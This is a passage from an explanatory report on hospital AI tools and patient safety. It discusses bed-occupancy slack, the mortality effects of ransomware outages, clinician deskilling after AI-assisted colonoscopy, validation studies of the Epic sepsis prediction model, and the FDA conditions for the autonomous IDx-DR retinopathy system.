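Software could easily become part of such a chain. Suppose a program predicts when each patient will be ready to leave, and the hospital uses its predictions to schedule operations. If it wrongly predicts on a quiet day that patient D will go home at noon, the next patient uses a different bed. On a full day, the same error could leave a patient under anaesthetic with no bed to go to after surgery. The program is equally accurate on both days, but on the full day the hospital has no spare bed.

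Cook and Rasmussen also describe how staff protect themselves when a hospital is full. They may exaggerate how ill their patients are to get more nurses, claim that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to reserve the bed for someone else. Each tactic makes sense for the staff who use it but keeps the hospital full. These tactics may also corrupt the data that decision support uses. A risk score that uses nurses' severity ratings would be least reliable when staff had the most reason to exaggerate.

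They warn that information technology is itself "a potent form of coupling". It links units that used to work separately, and it can restrict how staff adapt to local conditions, as they say happened with some systems that require nurses to scan a bar code before giving a drug. They also doubt that hospitals will keep the safety that new technology provides. A hospital might install an alert that detects deterioration earlier, find that nothing goes wrong for a year, and then decide that each nurse can look after more patients, which would use up the extra time the alert had given staff to respond.

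One reason for this is financial. A full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so the managers responsible for keeping some beds empty also have to pay for them.

*Going solid* offers a model and some cases, but Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that there was little research to test the model. Later data from English hospitals are consistent with it. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals with a higher proportion of occupied beds had worse scores on a mortality index in several of the years studied, while better-staffed hospitals had better scores. This association may reflect other differences between hospitals, such as fuller ones serving sicker populations. The data also don't show whether the difference comes from a loss of buffers or simply from overwork.

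### Finding another path

When the slack is short, patients depend on staff being able to do the job another way. A hospital can examine this by asking about each part of the job:

- Can another test answer the question?
- Can another clinician interpret the result?
- Can another drug or procedure treat the patient?
- Can staff change the order of steps, for example by treating first and confirming the diagnosis later?
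- If staff have acted on the error, can they reverse the treatment?

The answers often differ for the same patient. Suppose software wrongly reports that a breast lump is harmless. A biopsy can check the lump independently of the software, and another radiologist can read the scan. If the software wrongly reports cancer, the patient is protected because surgeons normally wait for a biopsy before they operate. A hospital that let them operate based on the scan alone would remove that protection and make the error irreversible.

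Taking a reversible step first is often a good way to gain time. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has sepsis can take blood samples, start antibiotics and stop them two days later if the samples show no infection. The drugs may cause side effects, and widespread use encourages resistant bacteria, but the doctor can reverse the decision. Surgery and discharge are harder to reverse. Surgeons cannot put back an organ they have removed, and a patient who has gone home can return only if someone realises that they should.

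An alternative must also not depend on whatever failed, such as a faulty blood result. It must be quick enough, because the time it takes counts towards the time to correct the error. It must also have enough capacity for all the patients who need it. An on-call specialist can review one doubtful scan at night, but probably not the forty scans that would normally go through the software.

### What happens when hospital software stops

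Ransomware attacks, which use malicious software to lock an organisation out of its computer systems until it pays, provide some of the best evidence about whether hospitals' alternatives work. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when an attack began.

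An earlier manuscript by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, also titled *Hacked to Pieces?*, explains the method and covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. At each attacked hospital, the researchers compared patients who were in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals not under attack and took the difference between the two results.

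The size of the effect depended on the comparison hospitals. Compared with hospitals elsewhere in the same state, in-hospital mortality rose by 0.77 percentage points (20.7%), or about one extra death per 130 patients, though this could have been due to chance (*P* = 0.07). Compared with hospitals attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points (36.0%), or about one extra death per 83 patients. The increase was larger in the 31 most disruptive attacks, at between 1.28 and 1.87 points, which makes it more likely that the attacks caused the extra deaths. It was also larger for Black patients, at more than 2 points.

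In the manuscript's data, however, deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not rise similarly. Some patients who died during an attack might therefore have died within days or weeks anyway.

Nearby hospitals were a fairly good alternative for patients who had not yet been admitted. Attacked hospitals treated about 17–25% fewer patients in the first week, and ambulance arrivals fell by 26%. Nearby hospitals took nearly all of the displaced emergency patients, and the researchers detected no increase in deaths there. Patients already admitted, who may have been too ill to move, had to rely on whatever care their own hospital could still provide.

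Going to another hospital takes time, however. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* notes that a patient having a heart attack may wait longer for treatment if the ambulance must go to a more distant hospital. The delay matters most where hospitals are far apart. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* found that admissions fell by similar amounts in the first week, 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones. Rural patients, though, probably have further to travel to the next hospital.

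British evidence also links an attack to worse outcomes. In 2017, the WannaCry virus infected more than 80 National Health Service hospitals and, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, led to diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing* found a higher mortality index that year at the affected hospitals. The index covers a whole year but the attack was brief, so differences between the hospitals may account for part of the result.

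When computers fail, hospitals usually switch to paper, which requires more staff. McGlave and colleagues cite press reports from two cyberattacks on American hospitals. In 2020, one worker at Universal Health Services, a hospital chain, said that staff were using paper for everything, and another said that they had no access to patients' histories. In 2022, nurses in an emergency room in Washington State reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for. A manual procedure that works for an hour when a department is quiet may fail when the department is full and the outage lasts a week.

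Some tasks have no manual procedure. Straw and colleagues collected 316 reported harms from 59 studies of cyberattacks in 13 countries and from Reddit posts by patients and health workers. The patients at risk included those with time-critical emergencies and those, such as people with cancer or diabetes, whose treatment depends on digital equipment and whose condition can decline quickly. Radiotherapy, for instance, requires a linear accelerator and cannot be done by hand. The review does not estimate how often these harms happen. More than half of its examples came from Reddit, where the researchers could check that a post was relevant but not that the events took place as described.

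Many of the attacks caused limited or no disruption, but the serious ones disabled much more than decision support. Staff could lose patient records, laboratory results, scans and sometimes telephones. The death rates are therefore weak evidence of the harm from losing only a sepsis score for an afternoon, which would probably be far smaller. They are more relevant to a hospital's backup plan. If the plan for a failed sepsis score is that nurses will watch the electronic chart more closely, one network failure could disable both the score and its backup.

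Outages are also easier to notice than wrong outputs. Everyone notices an outage immediately, but software that is running incorrectly can go unnoticed for years, as happened with the thyroid reminders in Boston. Coping well with an outage shows that a hospital has alternatives, but staff also need a reason to use them.

### How alternatives disappear through use

An alternative that exists when a hospital installs a tool may be gone a few years later. Staff may lose the skill, the hospital may stop employing the people who had it, or the manual procedure may lapse.

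Researchers have studied the loss of skill most directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

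Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, so doctors who had become used to it still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out the examinations in both periods.

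The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software or not, so other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, so the centres could take more patients with symptoms or other reasons for an examination from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, including those with AI. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start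 also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their initial rates had been high by chance.

The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skills had declined. But detection rates would also have been lower if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed per examination, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference.

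Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues later described their work as generating a hypothesis and called for rigorous trials. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may not be losing skill so much as shifting their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or misleading.

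A later study found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team analysed 5,013 examinations and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

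| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This may not contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had gone, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using it on other days. Any loss of attention might fade once doctors know they will have to work without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, so the extra practice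 could have masked a decline.

The Polish design is closer to what happens in an outage. When software fails in the afternoon, the patient's doctor was using it that morning and has not had months of practice without it. Even if doctors' skills recover completely after a few weeks, they may be weakest during the outage, when the hospital needs them.

Other studies suggest no harm or even some benefit. Okumura and colleagues (2026), as cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, although doctors might have improved for other reasons over the three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors. The evidence supports a suspicion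 that regular use can weaken unaided performance, at least temporarily, but it is too weak for a firm estimate of how much. Almost all of it comes from one procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of such losses across clinical reasoning and found only the Polish study.

Reducing staff can remove an alternative even if nobody's skills decline. Suppose a hospital with three radiologists installs software that sorts scans, and managers don't replace one who retires. The hospital's policy may still state that a radiologist can read any scan urgently. But two radiologists now do the work of three, and they have planned their day around the software. If it fails, the queue grows at once, while recruiting a specialist takes months and training one takes years.

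Manual backup procedures can lapse without anyone noticing. A ward that moves its drug charts onto a computer might keep a box of paper forms for emergencies. The forms go out of date, the nurses who used them leave, and new staff never learn where the box is. None of this causes trouble while the computer works, so nobody has a reason to report it.

To counter the loss of skill, Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Separate records matter because a combined figure could rise as the software improves, even while the doctors who would have to replace it get worse. Both remedies require doctors to work without the software. If it does help to find disease, their patients may receive slightly worse care that day, which is a reason to use simulations or old images where they are realistic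 enough.

### Judging the busiest hour

A hospital can combine the time-slack test with the questions about alternatives, using conditions at its busiest instead of an average day:

1. Choose one specific error, such as a sepsis alert that fails to appear, and find the hours when staff would be least able to deal with it. These might be winter nights with every bed full.
2. Ask clinicians for the shortest time in which the error could plausibly cause irreversible harm, counted from the error itself. For sepsis, use the patient in shock.
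3. Use records from those hours to find out how long staff took to notice similar problems and how long they then took to treat the patient. Look at the slowest cases as well as the typical ones.
4. Work out the share of patients for whom the two times together exceed the time to harm.
5. Name the person, test or treatment that would replace the tool at that hour. Check that it does not depend on the same data or network, and how many patients it could handle at once.
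6. Find out when staff last used the replacement. If nobody can remember, run a drill.

The fourth step requires deciding how many late corrections are acceptable, which the formula does not determine. A hospital might tolerate one late correction in ten for a rash but not for a stroke. The records also omit errors that nobody noticed, so the true share is probably higher than the calculated one.

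If too many patients would receive treatment late and no replacement is ready, the tool is tightly coupled for that error at that hour, even if it is loosely coupled for the rest of the week. The hospital can change the arrangement for those hours alone, for instance by adding a nurse on winter nights or having a second person read unflagged scans when the emergency department is full.

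## Worked example: the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Several teams have tested its accuracy, and Epic has since released a better version. There is good evidence about how often the model is wrong but much less about how tightly it is coupled, because few researchers have measured how its errors affect patients.

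### How the model produces an alert

The original model uses a patient's age and other basic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. It combines these using penalised logistic regression, a method that gives each variable a fixed weight and keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones. Epic developed and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes.

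Each hospital sets its own alert threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and that a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

The hospital also decides who receives the alert. Epic considers a low threshold suitable for a rapid response team, which assesses many patients who might be deteriorating. It recommends a higher one for the doctors and nurses in charge of a patient's ordinary care, who have less time for false alarms. The model does not start treatment itself, so whoever receives the alert has to examine the patient and decide whether to order tests, fluids or antibiotics.

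The original model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so its score may rise when a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. An alert that follows would be correct, but the doctor would learn nothing from it.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

The best-known test of the model appeared in 2021. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its scores with the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays in the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an announcement from the university's health policy institute (IHPI).

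The researchers published the number of alerts at a threshold of 6 and the number of missed cases. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. Its negative predictive value was 95%, mostly because few stays involved sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays and in 5.4% of stays without an alert, so a nurse who saw no alert had learned very little about the patient.

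Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, even if they checked each patient only once. Patient Safety Solutions, in its summary of the study, gives 15 for the same approach, which is hard to reconcile with the counts in the table. It also gives a figure of 109 checks for each case found if staff recheck a patient every time the score exceeds 6 and look for sepsis that develops within four hours.

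The researchers also estimated how many patients the alert could have helped. Of the 843 stays with both sepsis and an alert, 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The model produced about 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients. In the other 660 stays, clinicians had treated the patient promptly without needing the model.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, with a low threshold and without the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It added that a hospital using the model in real time would probably have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed.

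The set-up was hypothetical in one respect, because the researchers left out stays in which the alerts could have reached staff. But it used the threshold the hospital had chosen, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. The original model's fixed weights also limited how much a hospital could improve it by tuning.

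Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. An alert might have led to earlier treatment for them, and a hospital could decide that this was worth the false alarms. But they would have benefited only if staff were still paying attention by the thirty-eighth alert, which a study of old records cannot test.

Much of the gap between the two sets of AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals differ in how they bill for sepsis. He also pointed out that clinicians miss some cases, and that a model built this way learns to predict the cases they recognise, at the time they recognise them.

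The Michigan researchers instead counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's criteria for tracking the disease. They also accepted a diagnosis code if the patient had two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours. Singh thought the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

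### Scores before and after treatment began

Kamran and colleagues tested whether the model was mostly detecting what clinicians already suspected. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, each time ignoring the scores issued after a different point in the stay.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
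| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that staff suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Before that first order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

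Part of this drop would affect any model, because the record contains little information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by the time staff first suspected it and 79 by the time the patients met the criteria. To isolate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. They attribute the larger fall to the Epic model's reliance on what clinicians do.

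The test may also be too strict. Doctors order blood cultures and lactate levels for other reasons, so an order does not prove that anyone had recognised sepsis. A warning that came an hour after a routine lactate order could still have been useful, but the test would not count it.

Other hospitals also had mostly poor results with the original model. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where an early warning would be especially valuable. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined its alerts in two county emergency departments, and later researchers list it among several studies that found the model poor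 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. TechTarget reported on a review of external validations published up to August 2025, which found an average AUC of 0.65.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Tests of the original therefore remain relevant to many hospitals, but they are a poor guide to the second version.

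Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Each had retrained the new version and was using it to alert staff, while the old one ran unseen in the background. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

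| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before criteria met | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The new version also overcame the most serious criticism of the original, because its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores issued before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures.

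A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's 37.

The last row of the table matters as much as the AUC. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour and had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. Many of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that staff did not need an alert, but Wong and colleagues did not check this.

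The researchers' definition of sepsis could also make the model look better than it is. A patient counted as a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody treated was never recorded as a miss. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which would help make the alert appear correct. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the switch did not add much to this effect, but this is weaker evidence about any effect that both versions share.

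Dutta and colleagues hid the model's results from clinicians so that alerts could not influence them. For almost six months in 2024, the model scored patients at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The number of sepsis cases varied even more, from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital comparing two published AUCs should therefore first check that both studies defined sepsis the same way.

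It should also check which patients they included. The 0.89 figure covers everyone who came to the emergency department, and 68% of all patients studied went home without being admitted. Many were probably easy to rate as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 by the same definition. These patients are more like the ones a ward nurse looks after.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of calculating accuracy overstates the accuracy of models that update their scores repeatedly. Most studies reduce a patient's many scores to the highest one. Tuttle and colleagues took this score from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, but only from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis. The calculation therefore omits any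 false alarms that patients with sepsis had before those eight hours.

Researchers ran the second version of the model silently for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, without retraining it on local patients. Calculated in the usual way, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for each correct alert. They then repeated the analysis hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and false alarms rose to 24 for each correct alert.

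Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce their number, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest this is probably because an early false alarm mutes the correct alert that would have followed. This is complexity in Perrow's sense, because a sensible remedy for alert fatigue can interact with a patient's changing score to hide a correct warning.

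The result needs confirmation because the study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and retraining might have improved the model. Dutta and colleagues did retrain it and got an AUC of 0.84 over the eight hours after each score, although they calculated the AUC differently. Patients whose alerts are muted have also had a recent alert, so staff may already be watching them closely, and the AUC does not account for this. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts should test the model with muting on, because its staff will use it that way.

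### When alerts changed care

Even an accurate alert helps only if someone acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial that made staff response part of the design. In one emergency department, a sepsis warning appeared in the electronic record and a pharmacist was automatically notified. Of 598 patients with sepsis, 285 were in the alert group and 313 received standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours with standard care. Over 28 days, the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 with standard care.

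This trial is better evidence than any AUC that an alert can help, because it compared randomly assigned patients. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the score. The pharmacist may have prepared the drug sooner or reminded the doctor to order it, and a less accurate warning sent to the same pharmacist might have helped nearly as much. The trial also took place in one emergency department, so it doesn't show what would happen on a ward at night with no pharmacist on duty.

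In a trial at a Thai hospital, which randomised groups of patients rather than individuals, a machine-learning alert had a smaller effect. The review reports that 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with 60.1% when they did not. The model was very accurate, with an AUC of 0.93, but staff were already quick, so the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

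A third study examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, the researchers reported lower mortality when clinicians promptly confirmed the alert. However, the researchers did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner on well-staffed shifts or in patients with clearer symptoms, and either could explain part of the difference.

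The Epic model has not always had this effect. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues, who found that patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when clinicians had the model. One would expect this if most of its correct alerts arrived after doctors had begun to act.

These studies also bear on coupling, because notifying a pharmacist shortens the time between the score and the antibiotics. This helps patients with sepsis, but after a false alarm, a patient without sepsis may receive antibiotics before a doctor has reconsidered. The pharmacist can also question the order, however, and an automatic order for antibiotics would save time without adding that check.

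### How an error could reach the patient

After a missed alert, the patient usually still gets the ward's ordinary care. At Michigan, staff often acted before the software did, since they had usually ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third premise of the argument for loose coupling seems to have held for most missed cases there, because patients had another route to treatment.

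Ordinary care is a less reliable safeguard for a patient going into shock, who may need antibiotics within an hour. If nurses on a ward check patients every four hours, that care can easily be too slow. But the patient would be in the same danger without the model, which makes things worse only if staff would otherwise have noticed the patient sooner.

Automation bias is one way this can happen. The hospital may also come to rely on the model, for instance by dropping a paper checklist that nurses once used to screen for sepsis. This reliance is hard to spot because each nurse may be just as careful as before.

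Some evidence suggests that hospitals now depend on these models. In April 2020, as alerts rose during the pandemic, Michigan paused them after nurses complained that there were too many, so it considered the alerts dispensable then. Wong and colleagues write in their 2026 study that they would ideally have run both versions silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals, including Michigan, were "dependent on these models for clinical care". This might mean only that managers were unwilling to switch off a safety tool for research. It does not show that nurses had become less watchful, but a hospital that describes itself this way should find out whether they have.

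Improving the model makes it more tempting to rely on. With the original version, Michigan patients who had no alert had a 5.4% risk of sepsis, only slightly below the overall risk of 6.6%. With the new version, at the threshold that caught 60% of cases, the risk without an alert was about 2%, compared with 4.1% overall. Staff then have better reason to feel reassured when there is no alert, and on average they will be right more often. But four in ten of the sepsis cases in the test still occurred without a timely alert, and those patients would be worse off if reassured staff checked them less.

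A false alarm first takes up staff attention. Michigan had 6,128 in about ten and a half months, or 19 a day, even if each patient triggered only one. At ten minutes each, they would take more than three hours of nursing time a day. A large hospital can absorb this on a quiet day, but when one nurse is covering too many beds, those ten minutes come from another patient, who may have sepsis without an alert. Kamran and colleagues warn of this diversion. An error about one patient can therefore delay treatment for another, even though their illnesses are unrelated.

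A false alarm may also lead to needless antibiotics. The doctor can stop them later, but a few patients will already have had a serious reaction. A doctor who knows that seven out of eight alerts are false has good reason to examine the patient before prescribing, but one used to treating every alert as an emergency may prescribe first.

The original model, as Michigan used it, was therefore probably loosely coupled to harm for most patients. Its alerts only prompted staff to check the patient, clinicians often caught sepsis first through ordinary care, and the hospital could switch the model off. This judgement is weaker for wards where the alert has replaced other screening. It would be wrong for a ward that gives antibiotics automatically based on the score, or for an understaffed ward at night where nurses check only the patients who have alerts.

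### Why the lack of a reported disaster proves little

The absence of a known catastrophe does not by itself establish that clinicians were catching the model's mistakes, even though hundreds of hospitals used it for years and it could miss two-thirds of sepsis cases.

The accuracy studies cannot support this because they did not measure harm from the alerts. The 2021 Michigan study excluded hospital stays in which alerts could have reached staff. At Mass General Brigham and at the hospitals near Boston, clinicians never saw the scores, so the scores could not mislead them or make them complacent. Wong and colleagues studied live alerts, but they designed their research to measure accuracy and say that it cannot show the effect on deaths. None of these studies counted patients who received antibiotics because of a false alarm or who were treated late because staff had trusted the lack of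 an alert.

Such harm would also be difficult to notice from inside a hospital. Suppose one in ten of Michigan's 2,552 patients with sepsis died, roughly the death rate in the 2026 study, for a total of about 255 deaths. Suppose also that reliance on the model delayed treatment in one in twenty of the 1,709 missed cases, and that one in ten of those patients died as a result. There would be eight or nine extra deaths in ten and a half months, which could easily be fewer than the ordinary variation from year to year. Each death would look like many others, because the patient was already very ill with a disease that doctors often recognise late.

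Any harm from the model would occur one patient at a time, whether the model is tightly or loosely coupled to harm. The absence of a disaster is therefore about equally likely in either case, so it doesn't help determine which is true.

The original model's errors may have had little effect on patients because clinicians ignored its alerts. Clinicians soon stop trusting an alert that is wrong seven times out of eight. This would be a kind of loose coupling, but it would not last if clinicians came to trust a better version. A hospital that replaced the old model with the new one could not assume that its staff would remain as independent as before.

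Better evidence would come from the patients whom the model misses. A hospital could run the model silently for some months before introducing the alerts, and record how long patients with sepsis waited for antibiotics if the model did not flag them, both before and after the alerts went live. If these patients began to wait longer while flagged patients waited less, staff would probably be shifting their attention to the flagged patients. Staffing and the mix of patients might also change between the two periods, so the comparison would be stronger if several hospitals introduced the alerts at different times, in random order. Mass General Brigham and the three hospitals near Boston have already run the model silently, which gives them the first half of such a comparison.

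## Worked example: IDx-DR and diagnosis without a clinician

The Epic model prompts a nurse or doctor to examine a patient, whereas IDx-DR itself diagnoses diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. Its American maker, Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx), now sells the system as LumineticsCore. Because the design omits clinician review of the images, any claim that IDx-DR is loosely coupled has to rest mainly on the time available and on other ways to reach the right diagnosis.

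### From the camera to the result

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes visits her family doctor. She sees well and has never been diagnosed with retinopathy. An assistant seats her at a retinal camera and takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four photographs over the internet to the company's servers.

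Software on the server first checks that the photographs are in focus, properly exposed and aimed at the right part of the retina. If they are not, the assistant retakes them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a procedure in which the assistant could make three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make three more.

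Photographs that pass the check go to the diagnostic algorithm. If the photographs never pass, there is no diagnosis. In seconds, separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a further algorithm combines their outputs into one result. According to Lee (2018), writing for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the software either detects more than mild retinopathy, in which case the clinic should refer the patient to an eye care professional, or returns a negative result, in which case the clinic should screen the patient again in 12 months. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* reports that the result goes directly into the patient's electronic record.

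The software analyzes only the photographs and has no information about how long the woman has had diabetes or how well she controls it. Her doctor knows both, but few family doctors can read a retina well enough to challenge the result.

### Conditions of the 2018 authorisation

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system it had allowed in any field of medicine. The decision, which Innolitics reproduces, covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The supporting trial enrolled people aged 22 and over. The system is labelled for use in primary care clinics, on stable patients without visual symptoms, and only with the Topcon NW400 camera.

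The labelling gives the clinic several jobs:

- refer every patient with a positive result to an eye care provider immediately
- retest or refer every patient for whom the software gives no result
- strongly encourage patients with a negative result to test again at a suitable time
- warn patients that the test does not look for glaucoma or any other disease

The company has to train camera operators and show that the training works. It also needs a protocol that defines which software changes are large enough to require a new submission to the FDA.

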